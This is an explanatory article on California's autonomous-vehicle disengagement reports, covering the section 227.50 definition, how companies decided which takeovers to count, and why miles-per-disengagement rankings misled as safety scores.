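# California's autonomous vehicle disengagement reports and why they misled as a safety score

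## What California required companies to report

California's disengagement reports were yearly counts of how often self-driving cars left autonomous mode during testing. Newspapers, investors and campaigners treated those counts as a measure of how safely the cars drove. They divided each company's test miles by its count and ranked the companies by the result.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required disengagement reports from 2014 until it dropped them in rules adopted on April 28, 2026. The requirement was in section 227.50 of Title 13 of the state's code, a regulation about a page long whose wording caused much of the later trouble with the rankings.

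### Cars, test drivers and permits

The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) essentially defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that together can do the whole task of driving for a sustained period, even if only on certain roads or in certain weather. The task includes steering, braking, accelerating, signaling, and noticing and responding to other road users, but not choosing the destination. A system's operational design domain is the roads, speeds, weather and hours that engineers designed it for. A system that can handle only suburban streets in dry daylight counts as an automated driving system, as does one that can handle a city center at night.

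California's testing rules applied to vehicles at Level 3 and above on the driving automation scale set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the car only assists a human driver, who must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must take over when it alerts them. A Level 4 system can also bring the car to a safe stop without human help, but only in the conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 system can do so anywhere.

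A test driver, or safety driver, sits in the driver's seat of an autonomous test car, watches what it does and takes over when needed. The DMV required test drivers to have held a license for three years with no more than one violation point, to have never caused a crash that injured anyone, and to have had no drunk-driving convictions in the past ten years. Companies also had to train their drivers in the limits of their own systems and in recovering from hazardous situations. A good test driver takes over before a doubtful maneuver becomes dangerous, and each of these early takeovers could add to the company's disengagement count.

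Companies worked under three kinds of permit. A drivered testing permit allowed tests with a test driver in the seat, and it was the only kind until April 2, 2018. From that date the DMV also offered a driverless testing permit. For this permit, a company had to certify that its cars met Level 4 or 5, keep a communication link between each car and a remote operator, tell the local authorities where and when it would test, and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the cars. (The names "drivered" and "driverless" come from the California DMV's 2026 *Order to Adopt*; the older rules called the first a "Manufacturer's Testing Permit" and added "Driverless Vehicles" to that name for the second.) Members of the public could ride in a test car, but the company could not charge them. A company needed a deployment permit to charge for rides or to sell or lease the cars.

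Few companies advanced beyond testing with a safety driver. In February 2024, 38 companies held a drivered testing permit, six held a driverless testing permit, and three had authority to deploy, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024).

### Section 227.50, clause by clause

The reporting requirement took effect on September 16, 2014, as section 227.46. The DMV amended it and renumbered it 227.50 on April 1, 2018, according to the history notes in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* (2025). The California DMV's 2018 *Order to Adopt* and its later official text, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), define disengagement in identical words.

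Subsection (a) required a company to keep data on disengagements from when it received a testing permit. It defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode either when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation required the test driver to switch the system off and "take immediate manual control of the vehicle." For cars with no driver inside, the second condition was that the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required the deactivation.

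The first trigger depends on detection, so a fault that neither the software nor the driver detects produces no disengagement, and a company's count may rise when it improves its fault detection. The second depends on a judgment about what safety required. The regulation contains no test for this judgment, such as a distance to the nearest object or a time to collision. It also does not specify whether the driver makes the judgment in the moment or an engineer makes it later from the recorded data.

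The definition of a disengagement is also much narrower than that of a takeover, which is any moment when a human takes the wheel. If a driver took over to park for lunch, or because the route was about to leave the mapped area, no failure had occurred and safety did not require the takeover, so Section 227.50 did not require the company to report it. The DMV's own summaries sometimes blurred this distinction. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), a California DMV press release, describes a disengagement as a case where the safety driver took control because of a technology failure "or other concern," which could include many events that the regulation leaves out.

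Subsection (b) required companies to file reports by January 1, covering the twelve months from December 1 to November 30. A company's first report instead ran from the day the DMV issued its permit to November 30 of the following year. A company that got its permit in early January 2018 therefore filed nothing until the end of 2019, and its first report covered almost 23 months. A company that got its permit in late December 2018 filed its first report at the same time, but that report covered only about eleven months.

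The rest of the subsection listed what the company had to state about its disengagements:

- whether the car was capable of operating without a driver, and whether a driver was present at the time;
- the type of place: interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility;
- the facts that caused the disengagement, including weather, road surface, traffic, construction, emergencies and collisions, in language that a non-technical person could follow;
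- who or what initiated it: the autonomous technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger.

The company also had to give the miles that each car drove in autonomous mode on public roads in each month.

Companies reported their disengagements and mileage on a standard form, the California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020). One table had a row for each disengagement, with its date and the car's identification number. A second table had a row for each car, with its total disengagements for the year and its miles for each month.

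The form had no field for severity, so a needless stop on an empty street and a swerve toward a cyclist each took up one row, and a reader could tell them apart only from the free-text description. It also had no field for what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, which a reader interested in safety would most want to know. Companies gave the type of road for every disengagement but gave miles only by car and month. A reader with only the reports could therefore count a company's freeway disengagements but not divide them by its freeway miles, and so could not adjust for how easy or hard the roads were.

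### Driving that stayed out of the reports

Section 227.50 covered tests on California's public roads. Companies did not have to report simulations, driving on private roads and test tracks, or testing in other states. They also did not have to report tests of driver-assistance systems below SAE Level 3, no matter how much of the steering and braking those systems did.

These exclusions make sense for a state agency that oversees its own public roads, but they make it hard to compare companies. Suppose one company fixes its early faults in Arizona and on a test track and brings only its mature software to California, while another does all its testing in San Francisco from the first week. The second company will report far more disengagements even if the two systems end up equally good. For the year to November 2019, the California DMV (2020) counted 24 permit holders that had nothing to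 report because they had not tested on the state's public roads.

The reports also excluded driving under a deployment permit, which was the largest omission by the end. A company that moved cars from testing to deployment stopped reporting their disengagements when paying passengers began riding in them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, lists 61.5 million miles driven by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. All companies together reported just over 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025. The periods differ, and the paper does not split Waymo's total by permit, but a large share of Waymo's miles must have been outside the reports.

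The reports still included driverless tests. Of the 9,068,861 test miles that companies reported for the year to November 2023, 3,267,792 had no test driver. The most familiar kind of disengagement, in which a test driver takes the wheel, could not happen on those miles. A company with permits for both kinds of testing could file a single report if it made clear which disengagements belonged to which permit. A reader who added up all the miles without separating them by permit would be combining miles on which a test driver could take over with miles that had no test driver.

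### Miles per disengagement

The figure in the rankings is a simple quotient:

miles per disengagement = autonomous test miles ÷ reported disengagements

An invented company with four test cars shows how it works. Its year looks like this:

| Car | Autonomous test miles | Takeovers | Reported disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 60 | 2 |
| B | 9,000 | 45 | 1 |
| C | 6,000 | 20 | 0 |
| D | 3,000 | 25 | 3 |
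| Whole fleet | 30,000 | 150 | 6 |

The company drove 30,000 miles and reported six disengagements, or 5,000 miles per disengagement. Some writers instead give the rate as disengagements per 1,000 miles, which here is 0.2. The law did not require the company to report all 150 takeovers, so that total did not appear on the DMV's form, and only the company knew how it had got from 150 to six.

Put more simply, the form had room for the miles and the disengagements and none for the takeovers.

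The number of miles per disengagement changes easily. One fewer disengagement would have raised it from 5,000 to 6,000. If the company's engineers had judged that safety required 15 of the 150 takeovers, it would have been 2,000 for the same driving. If the company had also run a fifth car for 30,000 miles on a quiet freeway without a disengagement, the figure would have doubled to 10,000 with no change in the software. For car C, the figure is undefined because the car had no disengagements.

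*Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) ranked Waymo first for the year to November 2020, with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement. Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, was second with 28,520.34. The gap is about 5 percent. The two decimal places come from the division and don't show how comparable the two companies' counts were.

### No passing rate, and a warning

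Section 227.50 set no passing rate. A company that reported a disengagement every mile complied as fully as one that reported a disengagement every 30,000 miles, as long as it filed on time. The DMV did enforce the filing requirement. In February 2020 it revoked the testing permits of two companies that had not filed a report.

On paper, companies also did not have to meet a disengagement limit to get the next permit. Section 227.38 included no disengagement rate among its conditions for driverless testing. Section 228.06 required applicants for deployment to summarize their testing, including total test miles, test methods, and every collision on public roads that injured or killed someone or did more than $1,000 of damage to any one person's property. The summary did not have to include disengagements. The DMV could refuse or revoke a testing permit if it found that a company's conduct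 posed an unreasonable risk to the public. An alarming report might have counted as evidence, but the regulation set no numerical threshold for that finding.

The DMV had also warned against the rankings by February 2019. The California DMV (2019) wrote that the reports offered insight into a company's testing but were "not intended to compare one company with another" or to support broad conclusions about its technology. It repeated the warning in 2020 and 2024, and in February 2026 it described the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies." These warnings appeared in press releases, but section 227.50 contains nothing similar. The DMV also published each company's miles and disengagements, the only figures needed to calculate miles per disengagement. Claims Journal (2020) quoted the DMV's spokesman on the warning in an article that also reported a 134 percent rise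 in Cruise's miles per disengagement.

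## 2012 to 2016: the rule is written and companies count differently

The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012), the law behind the state's testing rules, did not require companies to report disengagements. Senator Alex Padilla introduced the bill in February 2012. The Senate gave it final approval in August by a vote of 33 to 0, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012), and the governor signed it on September 25. Companies were already driving autonomous cars on California's roads, and state law neither prohibited nor specifically regulated them. Legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid interrupting this work while ensuring that it was done safely.

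SB 1298 required the DMV to adopt regulations by January 1, 2015, and let it decide which testing standards were needed for safety. The DMV added the disengagement reports itself, but it seems to have taken the wording of its definition of a disengagement from the law. The law required a test driver to be capable of taking "immediate manual control" after a technology failure or other emergency, and any car operating beyond testing to alert its operator "if an autonomous technology failure is detected." Both phrases appear almost unchanged in the DMV's definition. In the law, they describe what a driver and a car must be able to do, but the DMV needed more precise language to specify which events companies had to count.

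*Answering the Challenges of Regulating Automated Vehicle Testing and Development in California* (Nowakowski and Shladover, 2014) describes the difficulties the DMV faced. The agency had never regulated complicated technology, could find no technical standards to refer to, and had little more than two years to write the rule. Nowakowski and Shladover were researchers at California PATH, the Berkeley transportation program that advised the DMV. They stressed that failures are expected during testing and that the safety of a test program depends on the driver and the car together. On that view, a takeover is often a sign that the driver and the car are working together as intended.

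Nowakowski and Shladover also distinguished a system's competency, which is how well it handles the traffic around it, from its functional safety, which is how well it handles its own internal faults. Engineers develop and assess these separately, but the disengagement count would combine them. Two computer crashes in a day, a functional safety problem, would count the same as two failures to yield to a cyclist, a competency problem.

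### Google objects, and the DMV narrows the rule

The DMV held two workshops in 2013 and published draft rules on November 29, according to The IT Law Wiki. It took comments until January 13, 2014, and held a hearing the next day. It adopted the final text on May 19, and companies had to comply from September 16 because SB 1298 required a 120-day delay.

Google wanted the disengagement section removed. Quartz's *These are the secrets Google wanted to keep about its self-driving cars* drew on the company's comments to the DMV, which were released under freedom-of-information law. Ron Medford, the safety director of Google's self-driving car program, had also asked the DMV to limit accident reports to cars that were driving themselves at the time. According to Aubernon's summary of the Quartz article, *Google Wanted Autonomous Vehicle Driver Interventions Kept Quiet* (2014), Google argued that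 disengagements had little relevance to safety, that reporting them would burden both companies and the DMV, and that the DMV lacked "the engineering expertise to interpret the data." It also worried that rivals would learn its trade secrets and that test drivers would leave all the driving to the car to avoid recording a disengagement. General Motors, Chrysler, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz supported Google.

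The argument about test drivers deserves to be taken seriously, even though a company that wants to keep its trade secrets has an interest in making such arguments. If every early takeover makes the employer look worse, the employer has a reason to tell its drivers to wait a little longer, and a crash is most likely in those extra seconds.

The DMV kept the section but narrowed it. Aubernon wrote that companies would have to report only disengagements connected with safety, and that the DMV's purpose was future driver testing, once autonomous cars arrived, not to score one company's software against another's. The DMV's own officials described the new testing rules for academic readers in *Autonomous Vehicles* (Soriano, Dougherty and colleagues, 2014). They listed insurance, driver training, the register of test cars and accident reports, but did not mention disengagements.

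California agencies have to publish a statement of reasons with their regulations. In the statement for the testing rules, the DMV explained that its definition of "disengagement" was meant to keep companies from reporting every common or routine one. Google quoted this explanation in its first report, and Waymo (2016) quoted it a year later, because it was the best official support they had for leaving most takeovers out.

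Google complained that the DMV had ignored most of its comments, but narrowing the rule to deactivations that safety required gave Google and every other company a good deal of freedom. The DMV had good grounds for the change, because a total made up mostly of deactivations for lunch breaks and parking would have been useless. But a count of every deactivation would have been easy to check, since the car's computer logs each switch out of autonomous mode and anyone with the log would get the same total. The narrower count depends on each company's judgment, because somebody there has to review each takeover and decide whether safety required it.

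Many readers missed the change. Automotive Fleet reported in May 2014 that companies would have to report "any situation where the autonomous technology disengages during operation." The IT Law Wiki describes drivers notifying the DMV whenever they override the controls "for any reason." Even the DMV wrote, in its statement of reasons for the 2026 regulations, that the old section had required companies to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions," which is nearly the opposite of what it had said in 2014.

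### Takeovers the definition did not settle

Suppose a cyclist wobbles ahead of a test car, and the driver brakes and steers wide before the car has done anything wrong. Whether the company must report this depends on what it means for safe operation to "require" a takeover. It could mean that a careful driver with the same information could not have trusted the car to handle the situation, or that the car would in fact have failed to handle it. A company that chooses the second, stricter meaning has to estimate afterward what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

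The choice matters most for companies with cautious drivers. If reasonable doubt about the car is enough for an intervention to count, a company that trains its drivers to intervene early will report more disengagements than one that trains them to hold back, even with identical software. If an intervention counts only when the car was actually about to fail, intervening early doesn't raise the company's count, but the count then depends on an estimate of whether the car would have failed.

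Companies could leave out a planned handback to the human driver at the end of a route, just as they could leave out a lunch stop. But a human also has to take over when a car reaches the limits of what it can do in the middle of a route. Knight Science Journalism (2014) describes a case from before Nevada gave Google the country's first license to test self-driving cars. One of Google's cars braked to a halt at a road partly blocked by construction, and the Google engineer in the driver's seat had to take over.

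Under California's later definition, Google could have argued that this was not a disengagement. The car had noticed the obstruction and stopped, as its engineers would want if it could not go on. Because it was standing still, safety arguably did not require anyone to take *immediate* control. Under the same definition, another company could just as reasonably have called it a failure of the technology, because the car could not finish an ordinary drive without help.

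The California DMV (2015) wrote a tighter definition in its draft rules for deployment, dated December 16, 2015. It defined a "critical driving error" as a dangerous maneuver that puts other road users at risk. Examples included maneuvers that forced the driver into an emergency disengagement and maneuvers that forced another vehicle or a pedestrian to take evasive action. A count of takeovers would miss the second kind. This definition depends on what the car did and how dangerous it was, but the DMV did not apply it to the disengagement reports, the first of which came out a few weeks later.

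### Google's first report

Google released its report on January 12, 2016. It covered 424,331 autonomous miles on California's public roads since September 2014 and 341 disengagements. In 272 of them, the car handed control to the driver because its software or sensors had failed. In the other 69, the driver took over and Google accepted that safety had required it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why self-driving cars are still being driven by humans* noted that Google listed an "unwanted maneuver" by the car as the cause of more than 50 disengagements.

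By the time of the report, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles and been in 17 accidents, none of which Google maintained its cars had caused. Fortune (2016) wrote that this record made it easy to believe the company was close to releasing the cars, and that the disengagement report gave a clearer picture. A crash that a test driver prevents does not appear in the accident record, so a company with excellent drivers and poor software could have no crashes at all. Disengagement reports at least recorded that drivers had needed to intervene.

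Google also wrote that its cars had gone 785 miles between "immediate manual control disengagements" in the last quarter of 2014 and 5,318 miles in the last quarter of 2015, nearly seven times as far. Government Technology, which quoted these figures, also reported that the company insisted it was not trying to minimize disengagements. Google wanted to learn as much as it could about how the software behaved, and frequent handovers helped.

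Chris Urmson, who directed the program, warned against expecting the figures to improve every year. Google kept adding capabilities and sending the cars into harder situations, he said in a Guardian article that the campaign group Consumer Watchdog posted on its website as *Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes*. Tests in worse weather or more difficult traffic could make the numbers look worse for a time.

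### Replaying a takeover in simulation

To find out how much each driver takeover had mattered, Google recreated the situation in a simulator and let the car continue without the human.

1. Engineers take the car's recording of the seconds around the takeover, including its speed and the positions of everything its sensors detected.
2. They rebuild the scene in the simulator, up to the moment when the driver intervened.
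3. They delete the driver's braking or steering and let the driving software control the simulated car from that moment on.
4. They decide how the other road users will move. The recording shows how people behaved around a car that a human had just slowed down, and they might have behaved differently around one that kept going.
5. They check whether the simulated car touches anything, and whether it did anything else that needs fixing.

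Google found that 13 of its 69 driver takeovers were "simulated contacts", cases in which the car would have hit something if the driver had done nothing. The car probably would not have hit anything in the other 56, but Google found behavior in each that might cause a collision somewhere else, such as misperceiving a traffic light or failing to yield properly to a pedestrian.

Asking what the car would have done is sensible engineering, because a company with a long list of takeovers needs to know which of them reveal dangerous faults. The method also partly answers Google's own objection from 2014. Engineers decide later whether a takeover counts, so test drivers can take over whenever they feel uneasy without worrying about the statistics. Medford had already told state officials that simulation was more useful than driving on a test track because it let a company try its software under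 many more conditions.

The problem was that Google's published count depended on its own simulations and its engineers' judgment. Each of the 69 takeovers had led to either a simulated contact or a fault that Google thought worth fixing. So if a driver intervened out of caution and the replay showed the car behaving properly, the takeover was left out. To its credit, Google did not report only the 13 takeovers that led to simulated contacts, but included the other 56.

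A small change in the simulator's assumptions can change the result, as an invented case shows. A car is traveling at 11 meters per second, about 25 miles per hour, when a pedestrian steps out 20 meters ahead and the test driver brakes. In the replay, the software has to stop the car by itself. The distance it needs is:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

If the simulated software starts to brake after half a second and slows the car by 5 meters per second every second, the car needs 5.5 + 12.1 = 17.6 meters to stop. That leaves more than two meters to spare, and the engineers may conclude that the driver didn't need to intervene. If the delay is 0.8 seconds, the car needs 20.9 meters and hits the pedestrian. It also hits the pedestrian if the delay stays at half a second but the road is slightly slippery and the car slows by only 4 meters per second every second.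 An engineer could defend any of these assumptions. The pedestrian's behavior is even harder to simulate correctly, because the engineers have to guess whether a real person would have jumped back.

Nobody outside Google could check such guesses. Consumer Watchdog called the report a positive step and asked Google to also release its video and technical data on the incidents, which would have let other engineers repeat the analysis. The DMV told the Guardian it was reviewing the reports to confirm they contained the required information, and had no date for finishing its analysis or drawing conclusions. Checking that a report is complete is much easier than checking whether a simulated car brakes like a real one, and the DMV had no technical standard for judging the simulations because none existed.

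Journalists gave different figures for how many crashes the drivers had prevented. The Guardian's article used Google's figure of 13 simulated contacts. TheJournal.ie's *Google's self-driving cars are still leaning on its drivers for tight situations* (2016) reported that drivers had avoided 11 crashes, or about one every three years for a car driven as much as the average American car. 9to5Google's *Google self-driving cars would have caused 10 accidents in 2015* counted only the accidents that the cars would have caused.

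For the same cars on the same roads, the number of miles per event depends heavily on which events are counted. Counting all 341 disengagements gives 1,244 miles per disengagement. Counting only the 69 driver takeovers gives about 6,150 miles, and counting only the 13 simulated contacts gives about 32,600.

### Seven companies, and one drive counted four ways

Six other companies filed reports that winter: Volkswagen (with Audi), Mercedes-Benz, Delphi, Tesla, Bosch and Nissan. According to the California DMV, eleven companies held testing permits around that time, but the newer holders' first reports were not yet due.

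The programs varied widely in size. Consumer Watchdog noted that the seven companies drove a total of 523,958 miles, and that Google drove 81 percent of them. Volkswagen was testing two cars. Government Technology reported that the companies' cars had handed control to humans thousands of times. Thousands means at least 2,000, so the six smaller programs must have reported at least 1,659 disengagements over 99,627 miles. They therefore averaged at least one disengagement every 60 miles, while Google averaged one every 1,244.

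Part of this gap surely came from better driving. Google had been testing since 2008, and several of the other companies were still working through bugs in their software. But the totals do not show how much of the gap came from easier roads or narrower criteria for what to count. The regulation did not require a company to state how it had decided which takeovers were necessary for safety, or prevent it from changing its method later, as Apple did.

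In a hypothetical drive of 84 miles, the driver takes over seven times. The table shows which of these takeovers a company would report under four possible counting rules, and how much the choice of rule alone can change the reported count.

| What happened | Every deactivation | Detected failure, or driver had reason to doubt the car | Detected failure, or replay shows a contact or a fault | Detected failure, or replay shows a contact |
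|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver parks for lunch | Yes | No | No | No |
| Planned handback at the end of the route | Yes | No | No | No |
| Car stops at roadworks and driver steers around them | Yes | No | No | No |
| Computer detects a sensor fault and hands over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driver gives a cyclist more room; replay shows no problem | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Driver brakes for a pedestrian; replay shows the car yielding late but missing them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
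| Driver brakes for a merging van; replay shows a collision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Disengagements** | **7** | **4** | **3** | **2** |
| **Miles per disengagement** | **12** | **21** | **28** | **42** |

Counting every deactivation goes beyond what the regulation required, although it matches the DMV's description of the rule in 2026. Google's first report comes closest to the rule that counts a contact or a fault in the replay. A company could argue for any of the three narrower rules from the words "safe operation of the vehicle requires." Depending on which it chose, it would report from 21 to 42 miles per disengagement with the same car, driver and route. If it also counted the stop at the roadworks as a failure of the technology, each of those three counts would rise by one, and the best figure would fall from 42 miles to 28.

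## 2017 and 2018: the filings become safety rankings

On February 1, 2017, the DMV published the reports for the year to November 2016. By then 21 companies held testing permits, according to Fortune (2017), but only 11 filed, and two of those had not driven on California's public roads. The other nine reported 2,578 disengagements. In the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Harris began *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* by saying that a self-driving car had failed about every three hours in California. Dividing the hours in a year by 2,578 gives about 3.4, so he seems to have counted every hour of the year, including the nights when the cars were parked. A figure calculated that way can get worse just because companies test more.

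Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* gave the miles and disengagements of all nine companies, and its counts add up to Harris's total. Sorted by miles per disengagement, they make this league table:

| Company | Autonomous test miles | Reported disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
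| BMW | 638 | 1 | 638 |
| Ford | 590 | 3 | 197 |
| Nissan | 4,099 | 28 | 146 |
| Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 35 |
| Delphi | 3,125 | 178 | 18 |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | 3 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 673 | 336 | 2 |
| Bosch | 981 | 1,442 | 0.7 |

BMW ranked second because it reported only one disengagement, and a second would have cut its score to 319 miles per disengagement. Bosch, a German auto-parts supplier, drove about 0.15 percent of the miles but reported 56 percent of the disengagements, so the total of 2,578 mostly reflects Bosch's testing of three cars.

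Google's program had become a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, and most of the headlines were about its lead. TechRadar's *The most reliable self-driving cars belong to Alphabet's Waymo* and WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* both treated that lead as a measure of how good the cars were. Davies (2017) wrote in Wired, in *The Numbers Don’t Lie*, that it was report card time and everyone was passing, although he also called the logs unscientific.

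Waymo encouraged this reading, although Google had once told the DMV that disengagements had little relevance to safety. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) presented a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles as "a marked improvement" in the company's technology. Two years later, Waymo (2019) still said the reports helped the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job."

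Consumer Watchdog drew the opposite conclusion from the same reports. John Simpson, its privacy project director, said the technology "simply isn't ready for our roads" without a human driver supervising it.

### "Most competent" and "not safe"

The DMV published the next reports on January 31, 2018. Twelve companies had driven 507,126 miles and reported 2,304 disengagements, or one every 220 miles, according to *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (Bigelow, 2018). This average was as lopsided as the previous year's total. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch drove half a percent of the miles but reported 1,440 of the disengagements. Without them, the average is one disengagement every 584 miles.

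Edelstein (2018), in *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Are The Most Competent, CA Reports Say*, gave the ranking a day after the reports came out. Waymo led with 5,596 miles per disengagement, followed by Cruise with 1,214 and Nissan with 208. Baidu had 41, Nvidia 4.6 and Mercedes-Benz 1.3. Edelstein credited Cruise with 127,516 miles, while Bigelow gave 131,676, which would make its score 1,254. The ranking is the same either way, but the journalists disagreed even about mileage, which should have been easier to establish than the number of disengagements.

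Wired wrote that miles and disengagements could be combined into a number approximating a company's progress. Gaywheels' *Self-driving car data shows Waymo, GM in the lead* reprinted the passage. The Robot Report, a robotics trade site, went furthest, writing that Waymo's performance proved the company was ready for the thousands of additional minivans it was ordering.

Consumer Watchdog's *Latest DMV Report Shows Robot Cars Not Safe Without Human* covered the same 63 Waymo disengagements and called the technology unsafe without a human at the wheel. Simpson's main quotation was word for word the one he had given a year earlier. Section 227.50 set no passing rate, so each side could choose its own, and neither said what rate would have changed its mind.

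### Three factors in the reported rate

The reported rate is a company's disengagements divided by its miles, which is miles per disengagement turned upside down. It depends on three quantities for each type of road:

- *w*, the share of the company's miles that it drives on that type of road;
- *t*, the number of takeovers per mile there;
- *r*, the share of those takeovers that the company reports as disengagements.

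On city streets, for example, the number of reported disengagements is the city miles, times the takeovers per city mile, times the share of those takeovers that the company reports. Adding up the same product for every type of road gives the company's yearly count. Dividing by its total miles turns the miles on each road into a share of the whole:

reported rate = (*w* × *t* × *r* on freeways) + (*w* × *t* × *r* on city streets) + the same for every other type of road

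miles per disengagement = 1 ÷ reported rate

The equation holds for any company testing with a driver in the seat, because every disengagement it reports is also a takeover. It helps to sort the objections to the rankings, which critics usually listed together.

Complaints about routes concern *w*. Davies reported that Ford's two cars in California drove only on highways and only in good conditions, which is probably a large part of why Ford ranked above Cruise for 2016.

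Complaints about counting concern *r*, the share of takeovers that a company reports. Waymo used simulation to decide which driver takeovers to report, and according to Harris, it admitted that its drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year. If "many thousands" meant 5,000, Waymo's cars went about 127 miles between takeovers in 2016, compared with 5,128 miles between reported ones. Many of the 5,000 takeovers must have been harmless, but the difference between the two figures comes entirely from *r*.

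Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* described a takeover that Cruise left out of its report. In November 2017, a Cruise car was in a San Francisco crosswalk as the light turned red, and its test driver took over to avoid blocking pedestrians. Cruise told Jalopnik that immediate safety had not required the takeover and that the system had not failed. Jalopnik also noted that Nvidia counted disengagements at the start and end of a drive, while Nissan did not.

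A person involved in Cruise's testing had earlier told The Information, a technology news site, that one car normally had four or five safety-related disengagements in several dozen miles. Cruise reported six in nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco in November 2016. At a rate of four every 60 miles, it would have had about 150, which would put *r* at around 4 percent. This estimate relies on one anonymous source, but outsiders had no better one because Cruise declined to explain which disengagements qualified for reporting.

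*t* depends on the quality of the driving software, but also on the caution of the test drivers, the traffic and the experiments the engineers are running. In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) measured how much conditions can matter. They had a self-driving electric vehicle deliver mail around the University of California, San Diego, on two fixed routes in 2019, and the same safety driver made every intervention. The vehicle averaged 414 meters between interventions in the summer and 283 meters in the fall, about a third less. Paz and colleagues attributed the difference to the traffic and crowds when students came back.

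Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) give these faults more general names in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Exposure and domain mismatches arise when systems have had different opportunities to fail in different conditions, which here affect *w* and *t*. A capture mismatch arises when the people producing the data make different decisions about what to record, which affects *r*. A construct mismatch arises when the thing counted is not what the reader wants to know about. The equation cannot express a construct mismatch because it gives every disengagement the same weight.

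### A better car with a worse score

Suppose two companies have equally good cars, with one disengagement per 10,000 freeway miles and one per 500 city miles. Both companies drive 100,000 miles and count disengagements the same way, but one does 90 percent of its driving on freeways and the other does 90 percent in the city.

| Company | Freeway disengagements | City disengagements | Total | Miles per disengagement |
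|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway company | 9 | 20 | 29 | about 3,450 |
| City company | 1 | 180 | 181 | about 550 |
| City company with both rates halved | 0.5 | 90 | 90.5 | about 1,100 |

The freeway company's score is more than six times as high as the city company's, although only *w* differs. In the last row, the city company has improved its software and needs half as many interventions as before on both kinds of road, which makes it better than its rival on each. (The half a disengagement is an average over many such years.) Its score is still less than a third of its rival's. To match it, the city company would have to cut both rates to less than a sixth of their original values.

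Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The usual remedy is to apply the same mix of roads to both companies. If each drove half its miles on freeways and half in the city, the freeway company would score about 950 and the improved city company about 1,900, which is the right order. Paz and colleagues proposed dividing every trip by road type to compare vehicles on similar roads. One of their sample trips was 58.6 percent freeway, 39 percent regular road and 2.4 percent alleys and other places without lanes.

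Nobody outside the companies could do this, because California's reports did not break down the miles by type of road. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also lists this omission among the problems with the data. Consumer Watchdog reported that 112 of Waymo's 124 disengagements in 2016 happened on local streets, but readers could not judge whether that was a good record without knowing how many miles Waymo drove on those streets.

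Adjusting for only two types of road, city and suburban, would also be too crude. In October 2017 Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, published figures comparing San Francisco with the suburbs of Phoenix, some of which appear in Government Technology's *SF Traffic May Actually Benefit Self-Driving Car Testing*. For every 1,000 autonomous miles, Cruise's cars dealt with 772 lane changes in the city and 143 in the suburbs, about five times as many, but had to pass in the opposing lane 422 times in the city and 17 in the suburbs, about 25 times as many. FenderBender's *GM Making 'Rapid Progress' on Autonomous Cars* adds that they met emergency vehicles 47 times as often in the city. A correction for city driving would therefore depend on which of these situations a given car handled badly. Vogt had an interest in making San Francisco sound difficult, since Waymo was ahead in the rankings and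 did much of its California testing near its offices in suburban Mountain View, but his general point that "miles are not created equally" is correct.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise's report for the year to November 2017 is a real example of the same problem. Bigelow wrote that Cruise drove more than 125,000 of its 131,676 miles, or about 95 percent, in San Francisco. Cruise told the DMV that it tested there because the many people, cars and cyclists helped it improve faster. Vogt claimed in a post quoted by Business Insider that no other company was regularly testing in the city.

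Cruise reported 105 disengagements, or one every 1,254 miles, less than a quarter of Waymo's 5,596 miles per disengagement. Route mix alone produced a larger gap in the invented example, where both companies had equally good cars. The ranking therefore doesn't show which company had the better software. Neither company published its disengagements and miles street by street, so the rates can't be adjusted for route mix.

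Cruise's miles per disengagement also rose steeply during the year, which the yearly average doesn't show. In the first three months Cruise drove 11,839 miles with 30 disengagements, or one every 395 miles. In the last three it drove 62,689 miles with 12 disengagements, or one every 5,224 miles, which is close to Waymo's score for the whole year. Cruise did nearly all its driving in one city, so a change in *w* is unlikely to explain much of the rise. Better software could explain it, or a stricter view of which takeovers qualified as disengagements. Pickle's missing takeover happened in those last three months.

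In both September and October, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements. This doesn't necessarily mean it underreported disengagements, because a car can be in a crash without one. According to Government Technology, an apparently drunk cyclist rode down the wrong side of a street that September and hit a stopped Cruise car. The technology had not failed, and taking the wheel would not have prevented the crash. Cruise maintained that the other party had caused all of its crashes that year up to October.

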